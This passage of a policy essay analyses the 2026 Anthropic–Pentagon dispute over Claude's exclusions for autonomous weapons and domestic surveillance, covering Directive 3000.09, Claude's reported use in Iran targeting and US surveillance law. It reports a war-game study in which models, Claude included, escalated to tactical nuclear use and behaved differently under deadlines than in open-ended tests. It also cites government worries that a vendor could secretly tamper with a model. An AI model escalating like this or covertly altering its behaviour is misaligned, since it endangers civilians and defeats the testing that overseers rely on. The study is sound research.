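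A serious argument supports these statements. Armed force is the most dangerous power a government has, and democracies control it by giving it to leaders whom voters can dismiss and whose budget the legislature can cut. If one of Anthropic's exclusions left a city poorly defended, voters would blame the president for a decision made by company leaders such as Amodei, whom they had not elected and could not remove.

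The argument applies even if Anthropic's limits are good ones. Another company might refuse to let its model help defend an ally the company's owner disliked, or might exclude nuclear deterrence, and its military customers would then be constrained by the owner's foreign policy. Someone who approves of Anthropic's two exceptions has to explain why a company with worse judgment should not have the same power.

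The best reply is that Anthropic was deciding what to sell, a much smaller power than deciding what the military may do. The Pentagon could still carry out either excluded use with another company's model or its own software. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) noted that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed the Pentagon could drop Claude and find a vendor that allowed all lawful uses. Hegseth's own remark about having many other vendors supports this reply, because if it was true, a company whose foreign policy the Pentagon found unacceptable would simply lose the contract.

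In February, Claude was one of the few models available for classified work, and a senior official told Axios that replacing it quickly would be difficult because the other companies were "just behind" on specialized government uses. When the military depends on one supplier, that supplier's conditions can work much like a veto until a replacement is ready. The Pentagon did find replacements, and the BBC reported that it had stopped using Anthropic's products by the fall of 2026. The argument from military authority therefore had real force for several months, but lost much of it as other models reached classified networks.

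The argument also leaves open which elected authority should decide. Albergotti cites a Lawfare article which argued that the real problem was that a defense secretary and the head of a startup were negotiating terms that Congress should set. This criticism applies to Hegseth as much as to Amodei. Congress had not passed a law requiring AI vendors to permit every lawful use, so appealing to its authority gives little support to the Pentagon's demand.

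Secrecy is another difficulty, because voters cannot punish leaders for classified uses they never hear about. Anthropic could do little about this, because it could not see how the military used Claude and so could not warn the public.

### Exclusions, approvals and off switches

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". "Veto" can refer to several arrangements that would affect a commander very differently.

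Anthropic asked to exclude certain categories of use, which would let both sides know before any operation which jobs the model was not for. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, wrote that the exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas" and that no private company should take part in operational decisions. A later remark of his also suggests that Anthropic did not want to judge individual operations. In June 2026 he told Bloomberg that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which Amnesty International says killed 156 people. He said that such a use would not have crossed the company's lines.

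A vendor can instead require approval case by case. Michael claimed that Anthropic wanted an "approval role in the operational decision chain", citing its alleged demand for a phone call during an attack. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on that chain beyond its usage policy. Even on Michael's account, the Pentagon would have had to call only about uses that the contract already excluded. But he had noticed a real weakness in Anthropic's approach. If a company excludes a category of use and then offers exceptions on request, the customer does need its approval for anything in that category. Writing the exceptions into the contract beforehand solves this problem, and Anthropic says its drafts did so for missile defense.

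Michael warned in his memorandum supporting the designation that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a war. This would be the worst arrangement for a commander, who might lose a tool after troops had begun to depend on it. Anthropic had no means of doing either and never asked for any. After the company explained this in court, the government stopped relying on the claim and argued instead that a future version might arrive already tampered with.

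The Pentagon's practical objection to the exclusions was that their boundaries were unclear. The senior official told Axios that both exceptions had a large grey area around them, and that it would be unworkable to negotiate individual uses or have Claude unexpectedly block one. This is a better objection than the one about vetoes. Militaries routinely plan around fixed limits, such as the laws of war and their own rules of engagement, but they need to know what those limits are. The phrase "missile defense and similar uses" illustrates the problem, because officers and company lawyers could disagree for years about which uses count as similar.

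A contract can reduce the uncertainty by specifying who interprets it. For example, it could let the Pentagon interpret the exclusion in good faith during an operation and let Anthropic dispute that interpretation afterwards. Anthropic would then be unable to prevent a violation, but it already had almost no ability to do so with Claude Gov.

Michael also told Fortune (2026) that he wanted all of the companies on "the same exact terms because I need redundancy". A backup is useful only if it can do the same job. If Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT each have different exclusions, planners have to keep track of which model may replace which, possibly in a hurry. Uniform exclusions would solve this as well as uniform permission does, but the Pentagon would need every vendor to agree on them.

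### A lawful request under each arrangement

Suppose the Pentagon learns that someone may attack one of its bases in the United States within two days. An intelligence unit has bought phone location records covering everyone who passed near forty bases in the last month, and an officer wants Claude to search them for people who visited several of the bases. Military lawyers have approved the search, and they are right about the law. The request still falls under Anthropic's exclusion of mass domestic surveillance, because it means analysing the movements of a great many people under no suspicion.

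If the contract excludes the category in advance, the unit has known for months that Claude is not available for this. It should have another model or a team of analysts ready, and the officer does not need to call Anthropic or tell it about the threat. The search may be slower or less accurate. If the unit has no good alternative, the people on the base are in more danger because of a general rule written by people who knew nothing about this attack. The officer might then decide to break the contract, and Anthropic would probably never find out. Claude could refuse if its training led it to, but otherwise the search would run.

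Under case-by-case approval, the officer would call Anthropic and describe the threat, the records and the planned search. Someone at the company with the right security clearance would have to be available. That person may well say yes, which would give the military a better result than the fixed exclusion. But the company would be weighing the danger to a particular base against the privacy of particular people, with less information than the officer has. The unit could not plan on getting the same answer next time. Anthropic would also bear some responsibility for the result, whichever way it decided.

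If Anthropic has an off switch, the officer starts the search without asking, and six hours later the company notices and suspends the account. The unit has lost six of its forty-eight hours and has only half a list of names, which could be worse than no list if guards start looking for the wrong people. To use the switch, Anthropic would also need to watch classified work as it happens, which would require far more access than the Pentagon ever gave it.

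Under the Pentagon's lawful-use requirement, the search goes ahead if the lawyers approve it. That is the best outcome for the base in this example, where the lawyers are right and the threat is real. But the search also goes ahead if the lawyers are wrong, or if a later administration finds a legal basis for using the same search to find people who attended protests. A fixed exclusion rules out the search in all these cases. Whether someone sees that as the exclusion's main defect or its purpose depends on whether they trust military lawyers and their political superiors.

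### Aircraft makers and AI developers

Another argument for the Pentagon compares AI with ordinary weapons. An aircraft manufacturer does not choose the targets, and an air force would never buy a bomber whose maker reserved the right to disapprove of a war. Michael made the general point that you can't sell AI to the Department of War and then not "let it do Department of War things" (Fortune, 2026).

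The aircraft comparison is a strong argument against case-by-case approval but a weaker one against exclusions agreed in advance, because aircraft makers also choose what to supply. A company can build transport planes and decline to build bombers, and nobody regards that as taking over military decisions. A language model is harder to divide this way. The same copy of Claude can summarize a report, analyse a satellite picture or search location records, so a developer that wants to supply only some of these services has to set the limits in the contract or in training. The Pentagon can answer that an air force may put bombs in a transport plane it owns. That is correct, but the Pentagon does not own Claude and has only a licence to use it.

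Aircraft also have limits on speed, weight and manoeuvres, which the manufacturer sets because it knows what the airframe can withstand. Amodei's case about autonomous weapons resembles a limit of this kind. In a recorded clip that WBUR (2026) broadcast, he said that AI models have a "basic unpredictability" which developers have not solved. The aircraft comparison supports the Pentagon here, because the manufacturer gives expert advice but the military makes the decision. A pilot can exceed the manufacturer's limits in an emergency, and a commander may decide that the risk is worth taking. If unreliability were Anthropic's only reason, a strong warning in the contract might have been enough, although a company may also refuse to sell something for a use that it expects will kill the wrong people.

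The court found that Anthropic cannot alter a Claude Gov model once it is deployed. A new version has to replace the old one completely after the Pentagon and its cloud providers have tested it, and the military decides when that happens. In this respect, a deployed Claude is more like a delivered aircraft than a website that its owner can change overnight, even though AI companies keep changing their products.

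The developer has influence through the next version of its model. The military can keep an old model for as long as it wants, but AI improves so quickly that the old model will soon be far behind, and Hegseth wanted the newest ones within 30 days of release. Air forces also depend on manufacturers for upgrades and spare parts, but they can usually inspect a spare part, whereas Michael described an AI model as a "black box" in which biases might be hard to find. Testing reduces the risk of hidden biases but cannot eliminate it, because testers can try only a small share of the situations in which a model will be used.

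The most plausible version of the worry that a vendor's moral views could change suddenly is the government lawyers' argument that Anthropic might secretly adjust a future model to reflect its own judgments. A lawful-use clause would be a poor defense against that, because another promise would not stop a company prepared to sabotage its customer in secret. Open changes of mind are easier to deal with, because Anthropic could not add a third exception to a signed contract unless the Pentagon agreed. Its two existing exceptions had been in the Pentagon's terms from the beginning. Anthropic could ask for more when the contract came up for renewal, just as the Pentagon could make new demands, which is roughly what the Pentagon did in the fall of 2025.

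### Civilian control and the duty to supply

Civilian control of the military means that generals obey elected leaders and the officials they appoint. It does not by itself oblige a private company to sell anything to the armed forces, and the United States has not usually treated it as if it did. For example, when Google gave up its work on Project Maven in 2018, the Pentagon had to do without the company's help.

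A democratic government can create such a duty by passing a law, as it did with the Defense Production Act, and this counts in favour of Hegseth's second threat. Congress has decided that private preferences must sometimes give way to national defense, and a company protected by the country has no obvious right to an exemption. If Claude had been the only thing that could stop an incoming missile, few people would have wanted Anthropic's contract to decide whether it could be used, and Anthropic says its own drafts would have allowed that use.

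Hegseth could have used the act in two ways with Anthropic. He might have ordered the company to keep supplying the existing Claude Gov without the two contractual exceptions, which would have required no new work from its engineers. Or he might have ordered it to train a model that no longer refused certain requests, which would have meant making people build something they believed to be dangerous. Ordering more of an existing product is a familiar use of emergency powers, but the second kind of order is much harder to defend on that basis. Albergotti expected the Pentagon to use the act, but thought Anthropic might sue, arguing that the situation did not justify it or that the law did not cover software.

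Hegseth chose to expel Anthropic instead, though he and Trump still tried to some extent to compel its cooperation. Hegseth announced that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. Amodei had already offered to help, and on 5 March he said Anthropic would provide its models at nominal cost for as long as the transition required and the government allowed.

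## Fully autonomous weapons and the argument from unreliability

The United States allows its military to develop and use fully autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), although news reports have often described a ban. Senior officials have not confirmed whether the country has such weapons, but they have said it may have to build them if its competitors do. A vendor that accepts the lawful-use requirement therefore agrees that its model may control such weapons, subject to rules that the Pentagon sets for itself.

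Those rules are in Directive 3000.09, an internal policy that the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive sets conditions for building and using autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

### Directive 3000.09

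The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. Weapons that an operator is watching and can stop also count, as long as they can attack without the operator's input.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what an operator has selected, either an individual target or a discrete group such as a particular formation of tanks. Its software may find, identify and rank possible targets and choose when to fire. A weapon that followed an instruction to attack any tank of a certain model would be autonomous, because that instruction is too general to count as selecting a target.

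Anthropic's exception does not quite match these definitions. Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely". A missile-defense battery that fires by itself while an operator watches is autonomous under the directive, but it arguably does not take humans out of the loop entirely. The two sides could therefore use the same term for different sets of weapons, which may partly explain why they argued so much about missile defense.

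The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design must leave its users "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon can meet this requirement without a person approving each attack. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper that called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, and even between functions of the same weapon. Users can exercise this judgment in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without controlling it manually. A commander who understands what a group of drones will attack, and sends them into a particular area for two hours, may have exercised enough judgment even if nobody approves the individual strikes.

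Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the revision for leaving this phrase unclear. The military has a good reason for some flexibility, since a ship's crew under missile attack has much less time to decide than a pilot over a city. But a vendor reading the directive will learn little from the word "appropriate" about what its model might do.

The Pentagon's testing rules require it to test both hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. The Pentagon must test the system again after later changes, to check that they have not damaged its safety features.

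The directive does not require a weapon that never makes mistakes. It calls for reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and explains that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. Pentagon officials decide which levels are acceptable.

Most fully autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before the military fields them. Before development, the approvers are the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and has had a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research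 and engineering, and the approvers review test results as well as plans.

If the Pentagon wanted to develop an autonomous weapon around a commercial model, Emil Michael, who negotiated with Amodei, would be one of the three people who would have to approve it.

The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from the senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles or ships by attacking equipment, such as incoming missiles. Michael and Amodei could have borrowed wording from the second exemption for their missile-defense exception, though that exemption covers only "local defense" and might not extend to an attack on the whole country. The directive does not cover cyber tools, unarmed vehicles or software that is not part of a weapon system.

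The senior review's effectiveness is hard to judge because the Pentagon may hardly have used it. Breaking Defense reported in early 2023 that apparently no weapon had gone through the review in the directive's first ten years. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or the Pentagon had waived the requirement.

### Waivers and the 2026 rewrite

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but not the testing rules. The Barrier Removal Board might be able to waive those.

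Congress has mostly responded by requiring the Pentagon to report to it. The secretary must notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and send them a yearly report through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons the military has approved and deployed. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, the defense act for fiscal 2026 also requires the secretary to report each waiver within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected length. The committees may therefore learn of a waiver only after it is granted, and the details can go in a classified annex that the public can't see.

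On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required him to review it every year after that. An annual review makes sense for a technology that changes this quickly. President Trump's instructions could lead to either stricter or looser rules, because he wanted the military both to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make sure that its AI was reliable, which the memorandum defines as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. No new version of the directive appears to be public as of early December 2026.

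Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, thought 90 days was too short. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, whether from the weapons themselves or from targeting recommendations. He also worried that an adversary could manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing an accident, and that the United States might then lose access to bases or airspace abroad. Horowitz was less concerned, saying in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys.

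The rules may soon matter much more, because Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's planners are already working to near-term deadlines.

If the Pentagon rewrote its policy, the change could weaken a weapons clause that refers to that policy, as OpenAI's does, but it would not affect a limit in a vendor's own contract, such as Anthropic's.

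### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons because today's models are unreliable, but it did not argue that such weapons are always wrong. It argued that when a weapon chooses its own targets, a model's mistakes lead directly to attacks, and that even developers cannot fully predict the mistakes today's models make. Anthropic thought it understood how Claude behaves and fails, and it expected those failures to endanger soldiers and civilians. Amodei wrote that the company would not "knowingly provide a product" that endangered them. He added that these weapons could not yet be trusted to show the critical judgment of trained troops, and that the guardrails they needed did not exist.

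The developer has a real claim to expertise on its model's reliability, because it trained and tested the model and has heard from many customers about what went wrong. The Pentagon acknowledged this expertise when it hired the four companies to forecast the risks of their own models. General-purpose models are also harder to certify than most weapon components. The ethical principles that the directive applies to AI call for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses. Defining and testing uses is straightforward for software that recognizes one type of radar, but much harder for a model that people can ask to do almost anything.

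However, how often a weapon attacks the wrong target depends on its sensors, the terrain, the enemy's tricks and the rules for when it may fire, as well as on the model. The Pentagon knows more than Anthropic about those other factors. Anthropic might know that Claude sometimes misreads images without knowing whether that would matter in a weapon that also has radar, searches a small stretch of open sea and never fires near a civilian ship.

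The argument also holds only while the models remain unreliable. Amodei was writing in February 2026 about the models available then, which newer ones have since replaced. He said that the Pentagon had not taken up his offer of joint research. But his statement did not include an error rate or a test that Claude would have to pass, so the Pentagon could not know what would satisfy him. An exception based on unreliability would be more convincing if the contract specified what evidence would end it.

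### The Pentagon's reply

A Pentagon official told NOTUS that the human operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for using an AI tool lawfully. On this view, a vendor can report what it knows about its model, but the military's testers and commanders decide whether a weapon is ready.

This is a strong position. The military has more reason than any vendor to want weapons that work, because its own people die when they don't. It also knows the alternatives. A model that attacks the wrong target in one case out of a hundred may still be better than an exhausted crew that does so in three, and a vendor that looks only at its model's errors will miss the lives the model might save. The US government argued in a 2018 paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that automatic target identification can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians.

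The reply depends on the Pentagon actually doing the testing, and there is some reason to doubt that it will. The same official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been in the loop. The directive doesn't require that, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one with no operator in the loop. The official may have been describing what the military does in practice, but it is not reassuring that the Pentagon answered a question about its safety rules by citing a nonexistent requirement.

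Hegseth's wish for new models within 30 days of their public release is another problem. Putting a new model into a weapon changes the weapon's algorithms, so the Pentagon has to test the weapon again. If the change is large enough to fall outside the earlier approval, an autonomous weapon needs a new senior review before development and another before fielding. The Pentagon probably couldn't do all this properly in a month. It could avoid the problem by keeping older models in its weapons and using the newest ones for office work.

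### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Public evidence on how commercial models behave in military decisions comes mostly from war games. The most detailed recent example is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

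On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The options were described in words, with no numbers to show which was more extreme. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and informed only that model.

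Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79%, and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, GPT-5.2 reached it twice when simulated accidents pushed already extreme choices to the maximum, and Claude never reached it. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing badly.

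These numbers are alarming, but they are very weak evidence of whether a model can tell a missile launcher from a fuel truck. Payne's models were making decisions for a national leader, which nobody had proposed in the dispute with Anthropic. They were also playing a game with winners and losers but no real deaths, and some of their instructions described a leader who was comfortable with risk. Payne did not run the same games with people, so there are no human rates to compare directly, but he cites Lamparth and colleagues' 2024 experiment, which found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

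Payne's result about deadlines is much more relevant to weapons. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons only 17% of the time when a game had no explicit deadline, but in every game when the scenario set a time limit. The deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne could not completely separate the effect of time pressure from that of other differences between the scenarios, and 21 games is a small sample. Still, someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the open-ended games would have wrongly concluded that it was restrained.

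That supports Amodei's point about unpredictability better than the nuclear totals do. A weapon's testers have to worry about this kind of change, where a model does well in trials but then behaves differently because the trials lacked some feature of the real situation. Testers might still find the problem, as Payne did, and the Pentagon could include deadlines in its own tests. All three models are now out of date, so the result is better evidence about what to test for than about how the newest models would behave.

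### Claude and the targeting campaign in Iran

The war with Iran provides field evidence about AI-assisted targeting, though not about autonomous weapons. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude to make intelligence assessments, identify targets and simulate battles. The strikes began on 28 February, hours after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

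Accounts differ on how much Claude did. Manson and Chang (2026) wrote in *Anthropic CEO Doesn't Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* that the Maven Smart System uses Claude and other AI tools to help generate "points of interest" and speed up decisions. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) went further, reporting that the system uses them to generate targets, rank them by importance and help match weapons to them. If Maven counts as part of a weapon system at all, it would fit the directive's semi-autonomous category under either account, because an operator still selects the target.

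American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by 6 April. The first day's strikes average one target every 86 seconds, but that doesn't measure how long anyone spent checking each one, because many people work on targets at once and staff may have prepared some of the list long before the war. The figures also count only strikes, so they don't show how many of the system's suggestions people rejected, which would be the most useful number to know.

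One concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it properly. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told Bloomberg that targeting could become so fast that human decisions amount to little more than a "rubber stamp". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran Project Maven, said at a Stanford workshop that AI ought to give officers more time for each decision, but that ambitious officers may use the time to make more decisions instead. Shanahan supports military AI and knows Maven's origins, so his warning deserves some weight. But neither man measured how often operators defer to Maven, and high strike totals alone can't show it.

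One of the first day's strikes hit an elementary school in Minab. At least 120 of the dead were children, according to Amnesty International. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* cited a New York Times report that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States at fault. The school was on the same block as buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake. Science Friday, also citing the Times, reported that US officials thought AI was probably not to blame. Nobody has shown publicly that Claude had any part in the strike.

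Amodei did not know what role Claude had played in the strike, but he told Bloomberg in June that using it in connection with the strike would not have violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. He thought this principle "was obeyed here". He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and thought it illustrated why the principle was so important.

The Next Web pointed out that Amodei could not know whether the military had obeyed the principle if he did not know how it had used Claude. The criticism is fair, but his guess was reasonable. Investigators think the weapon was probably a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that the military usually fires at a target someone has already chosen.

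The harder problem for Amodei is that a human made the decision and the school was still hit. If the inquiry's preliminary finding is right, the records were out of date, and a person checking the target against them would have seen nothing wrong. A perfectly reliable model using the same records would have made the same mistake. Minab therefore does little to show that Claude is unreliable, but it is quite good evidence that a human in the loop can miss a terrible error.

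### A thousand proposed targets

To illustrate the value of having a human decide, suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets in a day, and 50 of them are really homes, schools or empty buildings. Suppose also that 20 of these errors come from outdated records and 30 are the model's own mistakes, such as misreading an image. A reviewer who looks at the image has some chance of noticing the model's mistakes.

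Five officers working eight hours each have 40 hours between them, or 2 minutes and 24 seconds per target. Suppose that at this speed they catch 30% of the model's own mistakes and none of the errors in the records. With 15 minutes per target, they catch 80% of the model's mistakes but still miss the errors in the old records. With half an hour per target and recent images of each site, they catch 80% of all errors.

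| Review of the 1,000 targets | Officer hours | Errors caught | Wrong targets attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (autonomous attack) | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 2 minutes 24 seconds each, old records | 40 | 9 | 41 |
| 15 minutes each, old records | 250 | 24 | 26 |
| 30 minutes each, recent images | 500 | 40 | 10 |

Anthropic's exception forbids the arrangement in the first row and allows all the others. The hurried review prevents only 9 of the 50 wrongful attacks, while replacing it with the most careful one would prevent another 31. In this example, how carefully the military reviews targets matters much more than whether it reviews them, but the exception requires only that it review them. If Claude is too unreliable to choose targets alone, the case for letting it propose them depends on the quality of the review, which Anthropic cannot observe.

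The results also change with the number of targets. Suppose that without AI the same staff find only 100 targets a day, with the same proportion of errors. The five officers can then spend 15 minutes on each, with time to spare, and they attack two or three wrong targets a day. With 1,000 targets a day, they attack 41 wrong ones, so the military makes about sixteen times as many mistakes while attacking ten times as many targets.

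It is also attacking many more of the right targets, which could end the war sooner and save more lives than its mistakes take. Amodei made a broader version of this argument to Bloomberg, saying that a stronger American military deters wars. The example can't show whether more lives would be saved than lost, because it gives only the number of targets attacked, and hitting a single school can matter more than hitting a dozen empty buildings.

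Now suppose a better model makes only 3 mistakes of its own, while the records stay the same. An autonomous attack would hit 23 wrong targets, and the hurried review would reduce this to about 22. The argument from unreliability would be much weaker, since the model would rarely be at fault. But the hurried review would also be nearly useless, and officers who almost never see the model make a mistake may check its suggestions even less carefully. Recent images would still reduce the total to about 5.

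The line between autonomous attack and assisted targeting protects people in ways that the table leaves out. An officer can refuse an unlawful order, or stop the attacks after the first report of dead children, whereas an autonomous system might repeat the same error until someone intervenes. The need for approval also limits how many attacks a small staff can launch, and an investigator can later ask the person who approved a strike why they did so. These are good reasons to keep people involved even when the model is more accurate than they are, but they don't depend on the model being unreliable.

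The restriction on fully autonomous weapons can also rule out fairly safe systems. A supervised system that fires only at incoming missiles may make very few mistakes, and a person who had to approve each shot would probably be too slow. Anthropic was willing to make an exception for missile defense, which suggests that it recognized this.

A better rule might therefore apply to the whole targeting process. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposes treating the software-driven kill chain as a weapon system. Under the current directive, that would subject software like Maven to realistic testing, and to further testing whenever it changed. Such software would still not need the senior review if an operator selected each target. The Pentagon could also set a minimum time for reviewing a target, require recent information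 about the site, and record how often officers reject what the system proposes. A vendor could ask for such terms in its contract, but it would be much more involved in how the military runs its operations than Anthropic asked to be. The Senate's draft defense bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" in planning attacks, but NOTUS found that it did not specify what that judgment would involve.

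## Domestic surveillance and the argument that the law lags behind

Anthropic's objection to mass domestic surveillance gets stronger as models improve, because a model that reads people's records more accurately is more useful for surveillance. The objection rests on Amodei's claim that some AI-driven surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with the technology. If he is right, a promise to use Claude lawfully protects people much less than it seems.

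No American statute defines mass surveillance or bans it under that name. The limits on the Pentagon come from the Constitution, several statutes, a presidential order and an internal manual, and they cover different ways of getting information. These limits matter most for two Pentagon agencies, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which studies foreign militaries.

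### The Fourth Amendment and records held by companies

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. Officials looking for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant, which a judge may issue only on probable cause. In the 1970s, the Supreme Court held that people lose this protection for information they give to a business. Under this rule, which lawyers call the third-party doctrine, the police could get a customer's cheques from his bank, or a list of the numbers he had dialled from his phone company, without a warrant. The Court reasoned that he had taken the risk that the company would pass the information on.

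Applied literally today, the doctrine would cover most of what is on a phone. The Court started to limit it in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which held that police conduct a search when they obtain a week of a phone's location records from a wireless carrier. On 29 June 2026, four months after Amodei's statement, the Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a robbery in Virginia had used a warrant to make Google hand over data on phones near the scene. Google's records located a phone to within about 20 metres, typically 720 times a day. The Court held that obtaining even two hours of such records is a search, because people do not really choose to share their movements just by using a phone. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was adequate.

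The police in *Chatrie* had compelled Google to provide the data, and the Court did not say whether the government also needs a warrant to buy such data. Laperruque and Ringrose (2026), in *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling*, argue that paying a company should make no difference. But they expect the government to keep making other arguments, such as the immigration agency ICE's claim that the Fourth Amendment does not protect location data linked to an advertising identifier instead of a phone number. They also expect the courts to take years to settle the question, partly because agencies buy data in secret, so few people know of a purchase they could challenge. Don Bell of the Constitution Project, a civil liberties group, told CyberScoop that Congress needs to ban such purchases.

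Intelligence agencies can also point out that the Supreme Court has never decided whether they need a warrant when they seek foreign intelligence rather than evidence of a crime.

### Wiretaps, foreign targets and the lapse of Section 702

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) governs wiretaps and similar surveillance for intelligence purposes inside the United States. The government generally has to show a special court probable cause that its target is a foreign power or an agent of one. With the court's approval, it can wiretap an American suspected of spying for Russia, and Anthropic's exception would not stop Claude from helping to analyse the calls.

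Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, let agencies target foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each one, and compel American phone and internet companies to help. The court instead approved general procedures about once a year. Agencies could not deliberately target anyone in the United States, but they could collect messages between Americans and foreign targets. *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, notes that the government calls this "incidental" collection. Agencies could then search the stored messages for a particular American, under rules the court had approved.

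Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, after Congress failed to agree on renewing it. Surveillance under it has continued because existing authorizations stay in force until they run out (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). It can continue through 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need an individual order for each target.

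In November the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, were trying to renew the law before the new Congress arrives. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who has long campaigned for a warrant requirement, opposed any renewal without major reforms. Two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, had already urged the administration to draft an executive order "if necessary" to fill the gap. A vendor that agrees to all lawful uses in December 2026 therefore cannot know what the law will allow by spring 2027. Unless its contract defines lawful use by the law in force at signing, the vendor has probably also agreed to any uses that later become legal.

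### Executive Order 12333 and the Pentagon's manual

Much intelligence work, including most interception abroad, falls outside FISA. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981, covers this work, and agencies do not need a court's approval in advance. When they collect information about "US persons", they must follow procedures that the attorney general has approved. The term covers citizens, permanent residents and most American companies. A student in Ohio is not a US person if the agency knows she is there on a visa, though most people would call watching her domestic surveillance.

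Under the Pentagon's Manual 5240.01, its intelligence agencies must have an authorized mission, such as counterintelligence, to collect Americans' data. They must take extra steps if the amount or sensitivity of the data creates "special circumstances". The head of the agency or a delegate then has to authorize the collection, restrict how analysts search and share the data, and consider further safeguards. These limits are real, and a large purchase of phone records would probably trigger them, but the approval comes from within the agency that wants the data.

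An administration can loosen the procedures in the Pentagon's manual without asking Congress, because the defense secretary and the attorney general, who has to approve changes, both work for the president. Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails* slightly overstates this when it suggests that the Pentagon could create mass surveillance systems simply by changing its own policies, since the Pentagon can't change the procedures alone and the statutes would still apply.

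The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally forbids the armed forces to enforce domestic law, for example by making arrests, unless the Constitution or Congress authorizes it. The act does much less to restrict what military analysts may read about people. Another statute lets the Pentagon give civilian police information it came across in normal operations, so an intelligence file can lead to an arrest without any soldier taking part.

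### Data that anyone can buy

Data brokers get location records from the makers of phone apps and resell them, sometimes through defense contractors. They also sell browsing records, purchase histories and demographic details. Wyden (2024) published letters in which Ronald Moultrie, then under secretary of defense for intelligence and security, confirmed that several Pentagon agencies buy data associated with phones inside the United States. The NSA buys records of domestic internet traffic, which show which computers communicated but not what they sent. Its director wrote that the agency does not buy location data from phones known to be in the country.

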